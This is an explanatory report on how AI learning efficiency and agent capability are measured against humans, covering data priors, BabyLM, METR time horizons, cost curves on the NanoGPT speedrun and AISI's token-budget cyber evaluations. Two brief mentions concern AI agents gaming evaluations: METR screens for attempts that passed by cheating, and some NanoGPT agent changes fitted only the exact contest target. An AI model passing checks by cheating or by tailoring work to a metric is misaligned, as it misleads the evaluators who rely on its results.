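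Suppose S is 1,000 bits long. One learner starts with knowledge worth 600 of those bits and gains 300 from practice. Another starts with 100 and gains 800. For both, priors and experience add up to 900 bits, or 0.9 of S. If they reach the same skill and face the same difficulty, they therefore get the same intelligence score under the formula, although the second needed far more practice.

Under this definition, a model's trillions of training tokens count only as far as they help with the task. Evolution counts for little. Chollet describes it as a very low-bandwidth channel, which can pass on only information that mattered for survival and stayed true for a long time. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or at most 6 billion bits, and only part of it concerns the brain. Evolution looks vast only when measured in other units, such as lifetimes or the total computation used in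 some "biological anchors" forecasts.

Nobody can calculate these terms for a real learner, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet calls it "generally impractical" to quantify prior knowledge fully. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, ideally the ones people are born with, such as a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and geometry. He also says AI systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test. Taken literally, this would exclude every large language model.

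It is also unclear which parts of an inheritance are priors. Chollet wants to control for inherited knowledge but not for inherited ways of learning, because those are part of the intelligence he is trying to measure. He concedes that the line between them is blurred, and that the brain's machinery for finding its way around could count as either. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition.

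### Taking prior knowledge away

Researchers can still measure priors indirectly, by making them useless and seeing how much this slows people down. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used a purpose-built game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, fetches a key and opens a door. The researchers then changed how the game looked or responded. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

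| Version | Minutes | Deaths | Different positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background hides platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures (the enemy is a coin) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Background hides platforms and ladders, which also all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
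| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

The 20 minutes may understate the effect, because so many people gave up on that version that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Players of that version also still knew that things fall and that the left key moves a character left.

The cues that mattered most were the ones infants learn to use earliest. Babies have a basic notion of objects by about two months, but take until 18 to 24 months to recognise particular objects quickly. The experiment can't show how much of this knowledge comes from evolution and how much from childhood.

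Dubey and colleagues compared people with an agent on a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the reinforcement-learning agents of the time. Forty people finished the smaller game in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. Another forty played a version with unfamiliar graphics and needed 6,500. The agent, which started from scratch, took about 4 million actions on each version. The new graphics cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold, although neither kind of learner had changed.

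The agent had some priors too. It needed nearly twice as many actions when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, a design that builds in the assumption that similar images represent similar things.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

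### Words heard and tokens read

Human and machine totals are easiest to compare for language. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month. The LessWrong forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) lists training totals for recent open models, from 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. The table uses Qwen 3, at 36 trillion, and treats a token as a word, which slightly exaggerates the gap.

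| Learner | Words or tokens | How many times more Qwen 3 has read |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little language | 6 million | 6 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 600,000 |
| Well-read 20-year-old | 400 million | 90,000 |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 72 |
| Chinchilla | 1 trillion | 36 |

The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* expresses the gap as the 92,000 years a person would need to learn language at ChatGPT's rate. At Frank's higher rate for how many words a person hears, that is about 1.1 trillion words. The figure measures an amount of text by the time a person would need to hear it, and developers train models on that much text in months or less.

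Frank offers three explanations for children's efficiency: what evolution built in, what they learn through their other senses, and conversation with people who adjust to them. He adds that some of the gap may come from testing, because researchers usually give children simpler tasks with more help.

Counting sensory input can reverse the comparison between a child and a model. The LessWrong post estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12. The model's 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits each, contain 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so the child has received about 15 times as much information. The computer scientist Yann LeCun's 2024 figures would give a ratio of about 170.

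In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that people born blind, or deaf and blind, are just as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes recalled, without checking, that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data. If so, a blind child receives well under a fifth as many bits as the text corpus contains, and still learns to speak. The post's guess is that the other senses together supply about as much data as vision, in which case a blind child would receive far more bits than the corpus contains. Until someone settles that hundredfold disagreement, bits are a poor unit for comparing children with models. The objection does show that people can learn efficiently without large amounts of visual data.

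### BabyLM and the limit on repeated reading

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a human-sized amount of text. The Strict track allows 100 million words and the Strict-Small track 10 million. Entrants may choose their own texts or use the organisers' mixture of child-directed speech, film subtitles, children's stories and other simple material. According to Wilcox (2025), the organisers' review of the first contest, models can learn robust grammar from this much text, though not yet by methods that resemble a child's.

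At first the rules limited the amount of text but not how many times a model could train on it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so for a model with 100 million weights, one pass through 100 million words takes about 6 × 10^16 operations. A thousand passes take 6 × 10^19, though the run still uses only 100 million words of data. Repeating text helps, and for up to about four passes it is almost as good as fresh text, so an entrant with more computing power can get more out of the same allowance. The organisers found that 2024 entries with more compute scored higher.

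From 2025 the BabyLM organisers also capped the total number of words a model could read, counting repeats, at 1 billion in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, which is usually ten passes through the training data. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) justifies the cap on the grounds that children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times and that unlimited passes favour well-funded groups. The organisers chose not to cap compute, partly because it is harder to count and partly because it's unclear whether any entry uses more computation than a child's brain.

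*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports no strong link between compute and overall score in the two main tracks under the new cap. In Strict, the winner on language tasks scored 58.4, below the 63.0 scored by the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. In Strict-Small, the winner scored 58.3, just above GPT-BERT's 57.3.

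Better methods can make up for having much less data. GPT-2, an older design, scored 49.1 when trained on 10 million words and 55.4 when trained on 100 million. GPT-BERT scored higher than 55.4 with only 10 million.

Entrants' papers show that they can still use more compute under the cap. In Strict, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a model that beat the GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine tests. The team's models have 123 to 304 million weights, compared with the baseline's 98 million, so they use more compute per word. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a Strict-Small model that runs the same layers repeatedly. With 12 million weights, it scored 71.2 on a grammar test where a GPT-2 with 124 million scored 65.2, though its overall score was slightly lower (35.4 compared with 37.4).

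The organisers also count experience that a model inherits from another model, but the amount depends on how it is inherited. In 2026, an entrant may have a larger model write training text, and only the words of that text count towards the limit, which can be a few million. If the entrant uses the larger model's output probabilities, as in distillation, all the text the larger model was trained on counts, which can be several trillion words.

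Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models are trained on too little data to learn reliably from examples in a prompt, an ability that matters for fast learning. They had wanted to use simple prompts in place of some tests that require further training. They cite earlier work in which the circuits needed for this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least six times what a well-read 20-year-old has heard and read.

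Pretraining data also limits what a model can learn later. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 88 billion tokens restricted to the American primary-school curriculum. Larger models, reinforcement learning and examples in the prompt all improved performance on primary-school material, but none meaningfully improved it on more advanced material. A count of experience that starts after pretraining therefore leaves out the stage that made the later learning possible.

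### Does a fair comparison remove the gap?

The LessWrong post argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects and people move.

The post attributes much of the rest to practical choices. AI companies had plenty of text and little reason to make their models learn more from each page. The most sample-efficient game-playing programs practise inside a learned model of the world, but language models don't. Language models are also smaller than the brain, if a synapse is equivalent to a weight, which the post acknowledges is a rough comparison. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, while one of the largest models is rumoured to have 10 trillion weights, and larger networks need less data to reach a given level of performance.

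Most of the remedies it describes use extra compute to reduce the amount of data needed. In one, a model writes new documents related to those in its corpus and trains on both. This gave up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text.

Training a model first on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules, may be an exception. The post cites an experiment in which this worked better than first training on ten times as much web text. But Beinborn (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, reports that although such patterns helped models predict text, additional language data helped more efficiently, and the gain from the patterns did not carry over consistently to tests of language ability.

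The post concludes that the gap is not good evidence either for Byrnes's guess that a single gaming GPU could train human-level AI or for the writer Yarrow Bouchard's opposing view that such AI is far off because nobody knows how to make it learn efficiently.

Byrnes replied that the post had misread him, and proposed a fairer test in which a general learning program would get the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving. He argued that no existing program would then drive like a person, because developers would have taken that much easier route if one could. The post's author put the chance at about 60% that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but argued that such a model might not fit on a car's computer. Nobody has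 run either test.

Byrnes also objected to leaving out imagined practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, played 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important. Imagined practice uses up part of a human lifetime, because a person replaying a memory stops paying attention to the world, but a program can do it without using any environment steps.

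The post argues persuasively that 30 hours of driving lessons and billions of miles of training data are not comparable, but it doesn't establish that a fair comparison would show people and models needing similar amounts of experience. For language, BabyLM is the closest thing to a fair comparison, and its models still perform well below children. But most of them learn from text alone, so the lack of sensory input and conversation may partly explain the gap.

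### Three ways to count earlier experience

The small game from Dubey and colleagues' study shows how much the accounting rule matters. The table adds a hypothetical pretrained model that has read 36 trillion tokens and finishes the game in half as many actions as a person. It converts all experience into hours at human speed, counting 3,000 actions or 250 tokens as one minute. The person is 20 and has been awake for about 100,000 hours.

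| What counts | Person | Agent trained from scratch | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only practice on the game | 1 minute | 22 hours | 30 seconds |
| The learner's whole lifetime | 100,000 hours | 22 hours | 2.4 billion hours |
| Practice plus a share of earlier experience | 10 hours | 22 hours | 24 hours |

Each rule has a different winner.

Counting only practice on the game is simple, and it predicts how soon an existing learner will pick up something new. But it measures the learning method poorly, because the learner's prior knowledge makes the method look more efficient than it is, which is why changing only the graphics could halve the human advantage.

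Counting the whole lifetime makes the agent trained from scratch look about 4,500 times as efficient as the person, although the agent can only play this game. It also treats an hour of reading about tax law as equal to an hour of practice. This rule has no natural stopping point. If the person's total should include evolution, the model's arguably should too, since people with evolved brains wrote the text it learned from.

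Dividing earlier experience among the tasks that draw on it avoids that absurd result. The experience counted for each task is then its own practice plus P/n, where P is the earlier experience and n is the number of those tasks. The table uses assumed values of n: 10,000 for the person and 100 million for all copies of the model together. But n is hard to define and keeps growing. If the copies performed a billion tasks instead, the model's share of P per task would fall to 2.4 hours, and the model would beat the person.

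n is so large for AI because models can be copied. Once a model is trained, running a second copy takes only compute, as the LessWrong post points out, whereas raising a second 20-year-old takes another 20 years.

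## How can an AI agent's effort be compared with a person's working time?

Evaluators compare an agent's work with a person's by estimating how long a person would need for the tasks the agent can complete, or what each would cost for the same result. These methods can give conflicting results. By November 2026, the best agents could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. But when METR tested agents on a public optimisation contest in July, it estimated that people were better value than the best agent on any budget above about $3,300.

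### From human times to a time horizon

METR usually quotes time horizons, which measure tasks in human working time, for a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR applied it to a later set of 228 tasks:

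1. METR times people on each task. About four software engineers usually attempt it, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For times of one hour and four hours, that is two hours.) Where too few people succeeded, or the timings were unusable, METR used an expert's value instead. This applied to 29% of the tasks.
2. The agent attempts each task several times, normally six, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR also looks for attempts that passed by cheating.
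3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

   ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β is how much its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the log-odds of success are zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). Tasks from large groups of similar tasks get less weight.

If t is measured in minutes, an agent with α = 4.14 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of two hours. Its predicted chance of success is 65% on a one-hour task and 35% on a four-hour one. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

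Unlike an agent-workday, a time horizon does not depend on the agent's own running time. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, mostly because they take fewer actions.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt would therefore not have changed the result on many of these tasks.

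### The latest figures, and how far to trust them

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set had few very long tasks, that more of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses, and that the best models were close to solving every task in the set. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set.

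*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

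The hours in METR's time horizons are those of skilled contractors, who have about five years' experience on average but come to each task without background knowledge. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and expects employees who already know the project to be quicker. An agent with an eight-hour horizon might therefore save one of those employees much less than eight hours.

They also come from a particular kind of task. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear instructions, and can be marked by a program. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the November update, which included some work that calls for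 judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The growth rate is more dependable than the horizons themselves. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's timings were off by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47% because the tasks then count as longer.

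Changing the tasks affects both the estimates and the doubling time. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. ErnestScribbler also points to a possible bias that only METR has the data to check. If stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong.

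### The same hours inside a company

OpenAI's November report sorts its researchers' real assignments by the time a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

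These rates are far below what a one-week horizon would suggest. If METR's curve passes through the two October figures, with each band taken at its geometric midpoint, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes. The horizon inside OpenAI would have doubled about every five months, more slowly than METR's trend.

The 80% horizon changes little in the same calculation, from about 13 minutes to 16. That figure lies well outside the measured range, and we can't check the curve's fit with only two points. But it agrees with a more detailed comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). Naam estimated METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models. For the best models available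 on 1 September, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times the OpenAI figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes.

Naam concludes that charts based on METR's method badly overstate what agents can do in real research. There is a gap between the charts and agents' results in real research, but ability doesn't explain all of it. OpenAI estimated the hours without timing any attempts, and a task counts as a success only if nobody stepped in. Results also depend on the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write the code that serves models to users.

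An 80% horizon is especially sensitive to requests that no one could complete as written. If a quarter of assignments were impossible or lacked vital information, success could never exceed 75%, so there would be no 80% horizon at any length. Naam acknowledges this objection, but it explains less of the gap at 50%, where a 40-hour week is about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours. METR's horizon is better evidence of what agents can do with a well-specified problem than of how much of a researcher's week they can take over.

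### One pair of curves, several verdicts

A time horizon does not specify the amount of money, tokens or time the agent may use. METR normally gives agents enough tokens for their success rate to level off, which works only if it does level off. In July 2026, METR surveyed the alternatives, using one curve for the agent and one for the person. Each curve shows the score reached with a given amount of one of these resources. The curves can be compared directly only if they use the same unit, and METR considers money the natural choice.

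Suppose a person earns $100 an hour and gains one point per hour on some task. An agent scores 10 points for the first $100 and gains another 10 each time its spending rises tenfold.

| Spending | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | 1 |
| $1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| $2,400 | 24 | 24 |
| $4,000 | 26 | 40 |
| $10,000 | 30 | 100 |

*Score at fixed spending* compares the two scores at one budget. *Spending at fixed score* compares what each needs to reach one target. The *crossing point* is the budget at which the curves meet. METR also describes a continuous time horizon, which is the human time needed to match the agent's score, and a measure of how much money the agent could save. All of these come from the same two curves:

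| Metric | Choice of budget or target | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | $1,000 | The agent scores twice as much |
| Score at fixed spending | $4,000 | The person scores about 1.5 times as much |
| Spending at fixed score | 10 points | The agent costs a tenth as much |
| Spending at fixed score | 30 points | The agent costs 3.3 times as much |
| Crossing point | None needed | The agent is better value below $2,400 |
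| Continuous time horizon | $1,000 for the agent | The agent does 20 hours of human work |
| Largest saving | None needed | The agent saves about $1,200 |

The saving is greatest when the agent spends about $430. It then scores 16.4 points, which would cost $1,640 in wages. Beyond that, the agent's next point costs more than the person's, so it makes sense to hand the work to the person well before the crossing point, provided the person's work goes just as well from there.

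A company choosing how to spend a fixed budget needs the first metric, and one with a fixed target needs the second. The crossing point can be used without choosing a budget or target beforehand, but there is no crossing point once the agent is better at every budget. METR notes that the ratio of costs at a fixed score would still work in that case. If both curves flatten out early, the choice of metric matters little, and an ordinary score is enough.

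The curves are hard to measure because people and agents both plan differently for a day's work than for a week's. The score one day into a week-long attempt may therefore be lower than the score from a one-day attempt. METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how the scoring works.

Agents' and human experts' curves crossed in this way in METR's RE-Bench (2024), which set seven machine-learning research tasks and collected 71 attempts by 61 experts. With two hours, every agent METR tested did better than the experts. With eight hours, the experts did better than the best agents, and the experts' scores kept rising rapidly when METR took the best of several attempts. The agents used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which later models have long since overtaken, so the results are now mainly of interest for the shape of the curves. RE-Bench also measured effort in hours.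 Agents and people cost different amounts per hour, so the curves could have crossed earlier or later if effort had been measured in dollars.

### The expenditure horizon on NanoGPT

METR used the crossing point to compare agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model in the shortest time. It calls the result an expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement.

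The human curve comes mainly from two sources. In interviews, two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8% of the training time, or 14 hours per 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 used the code and discussions to estimate the effort behind every record, at 10 hours per 1%. It had underestimated the effort for those six records, so METR multiplied Claude's estimates by 1.58, which gives 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500.

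For the agents' curves, METR had six models try to shorten training time, starting from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each could spend about $10,000 over five days, with 32 H100 GPUs for experiments. METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times to rule out lucky timings.

The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished, leaving them with expenditure horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1%. METR equates this with one or two human contributions.

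The contest's maintainer thought that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes good enough to adopt. The maintainer particularly praised a better way to load training data that GPT-5.5 had found. Other changes, such as freezing part of the network just before the model reached the contest's target, worked only because they fitted that exact target. Most were small adjustments to settings, which were less useful for training other models.

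Even if an agent beats a person with $1,000, running it ten times doesn't beat a person with $10,000. METR's explanation is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement. Once the first run has found most of those, later runs have little left to find, while people can still try other kinds. The result therefore also depends on the starting point. An AI system had already set at least one of the earlier records, which probably left less for METR's agents to discover.

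The dollar figures are very sensitive to the human estimate:

| Assumed human cost per 1% | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest cost GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon. METR expected the improvement at the crossing point to vary less than the spending. This holds at the higher human costs, where Opus 4.8 crosses the human line at gains of 1.3% and 1.4%, but at $1,000 per 1% it crosses at only 0.12%.

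The human cost could well be higher than $2,500. METR estimates that all the contest's records took about 1,650 hours in total, but this leaves out background thinking and discussion, which one of the two contributors put at roughly 500 hours over a year. The estimates also exclude the research papers that inspired some records, and spending on GPUs, though the contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on GPUs across all their records. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, and METR thinks a better harness would waste less.

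Still, the tests provide no evidence that agents working alone were transforming this contest. Even METR's largest central estimate, $3,300, is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that people had put in.

But most researchers use agents as assistants, and an agent that falls behind a person on its own may still save that person time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to speed up a training script. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the score that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This 1.8-fold speedup compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI. It also leaves out how long the agents ran and what they cost.

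### Were longer horizons bought with higher spending?

An agent may handle longer tasks because it has become more capable or because its users spend more on each one. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) proposes separating the two using the hourly cost, which is the price of attempting a task at the model's 50% horizon divided by the hours a person would need for it. In the invented example above, raising the agent's budget from $100 to $10,000 extends its continuous horizon from 10 hours to 30. The hourly cost rises from $10 to $333, although the agent hasn't changed.

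METR's total spending on each model cannot be used to compare the model's cost with a person's, because METR often keeps spending long after the success rate has levelled off. Ord instead used a chart of time horizon against cost that METR published with its GPT-5 results. For each model, Ord found the "sweet spot" where the model does an hour's worth of human work for the least money. The cost at that point ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer.

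Models cost much more per hour near the limits of their ability. Grok 4's price rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

For GPT-5, tasks 2.7 times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much. The extra length accounts for a factor of 2.7, and the remaining factor of about nine is higher spending for each hour the task would take a person. A person would also charge more for a longer job, so only the factor of nine suggests that the longer horizon comes from spending more. Ord makes the same allowance, noting that if horizons and total costs both tripled each year, agents would stay exactly as competitive with people as before.

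Failed attempts raise the cost of each success. At $350 an hour, an attempt by o3 at a 90-minute task costs $525. With a 50% success rate, each success costs $1,050, compared with $180 for the engineer. This assumes that a failed task is worth retrying, but GPT-5's results suggest that it often isn't.

Ord found that models with longer horizons also had higher hourly costs, and called this moderate evidence that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable growth in spending. The sample was small, and Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date, although the claim is about growth over time. He also suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were too high, because METR had estimated them from an older model. A later METR chart that used tokens instead of dollars showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest.

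There is good evidence that spending can't be the whole explanation. On NanoGPT, extra spending didn't improve GPT-5's or Claude Opus 4.1's results, whereas GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real progress with similar budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by being able to do more tasks, and more reliably, rather than by using fewer tokens on the same tasks. Folkerts and colleagues, whose study of simulated cyberattacks METR quotes, thought both kinds of improvement were likely.

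But this partly supports Ord. If new models mostly extend what is possible at high spending, the longest horizons will also be the most expensive when they first appear. Gundlach and colleagues, whom METR also cites, found that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls dramatically over time, while the best available performance keeps requiring more spending. An expensive new ability may therefore become affordable before long, but the headline horizon doesn't show when. METR could largely settle the matter by publishing each horizon with its hourly cost, as Ord asked.

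### Can hours measure difficulty at all?

A more basic objection is that the time a task takes doesn't measure its difficulty. A task can take a person eight hours because it has many easy steps, or because one step requires an idea that most people never have. METR's human times also come only from people who succeeded, so if one engineer in ten solves a problem, in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. For some judgments, such as which research question to pursue, spending more hours may not make an average person any more likely to choose well.

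Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI, then compared that difficulty with the time the task takes a person. Overall, longer tasks were harder, and the relationship was strong. But difficulty stayed nearly the same for tasks between about two and 30 minutes long. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

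This weakens the common reading of METR's chart, in which every doubling represents the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they question what a given jump means. They recommend publishing a plot of human time against AI difficulty with every set of horizons, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks, because the relationship could bend again at those lengths.

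*BRIDGE* (2026) uses the same relationship in reverse, to predict human time from difficulty. It estimates difficulty from which models solve which tasks, converts that into human time using METR's data, and predicts human times for other benchmarks in coding, machine learning, office work and cybersecurity. These predictions could not work if human time and difficulty were unrelated. But the conversion assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found would distort predictions most for tasks of a few minutes.

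Another test used Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with one in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time humans take. Both curves ranked the models similarly and gave similar horizons, which suggests that the choice of curve matters little for these puzzles. The paper still treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark, since they depend on who supplied the human times, which tasks the benchmark includes, and how many attempts each model made.

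On that reading, "a 40-hour horizon" is incomplete without the task set and the human baseline. If no person has solved a problem, evaluators have no human hours to report, so they can only compare AI systems with one another, by the resources each uses to reach the solution.

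## How does the budget change what a dangerous-capability test finds?

The same model can fall below or above a danger threshold, depending on how many tokens the tester lets it use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *More compute, more capability* in July 2026. The paper reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated cyber time horizon of the best models from about two hours to about 14. An attempt at the higher limit cost only about $10 on average.

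### AISI's experiments

AISI's main cyber suite consists of self-contained security exercises, each with a goal that a program can check. Experts were timed on over a third of them, and AISI relies on expert estimates for the rest. Its cyber time horizons use an 80% success rate.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes the first tests with large budgets. AISI let models released by the end of November 2025 use up to 50 million tokens, and the security company Irregular ran a parallel test on its own tasks. Each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from higher limits than older ones did.

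The July study converted such results into time horizons. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with a limit of 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

The two-hour and 14-hour figures for the best models are less certain than the direction of the change. The longest task in the suite is 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), so 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. AISI also warns in that post that, without the 2.5-million limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, each eight hours or more, on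 every attempt. A two-hour horizon would not predict that, so the two-hour figure may describe the fitted trend better than it describes the best model.

### Why a token limit stops the longest tasks first

Longer tasks generally take more tokens, so a fixed token limit interrupts long tasks but not short ones. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens any tested agent needed to solve it. The relationship was a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0.

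AISI doesn't specify which quantity the exponent applies to. In its examples, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. These fit better if

human time ∝ (fewest tokens)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0.

On the opposite reading, an hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which is too small an increase to go from thousands of tokens to millions. On the reading that fits, a task ten times as long needs 10 to 27 times as many tokens. Raising the token limit 20-fold therefore brings tasks 8 to 20 times as long within reach, if the model is able to do them. The best models' horizon rose sevenfold, just below that range.

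The relationship is too loose to set a budget for any particular task. It is based on the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed, so most attempts need more. It also leaves out tasks no agent solved. Mythos Preview's results suggest that the minimum is already falling. If an hour-long task takes a million tokens, the formula gives 8 to 20 million for an eight-hour task, but Mythos Preview solved tasks of that length with 2.5 million.

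*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) looked at total token use on coding tasks, whether or not the agent succeeded, and found a much weaker link with difficulty. The rank correlation between experts' difficulty ratings and token use was 0.32. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

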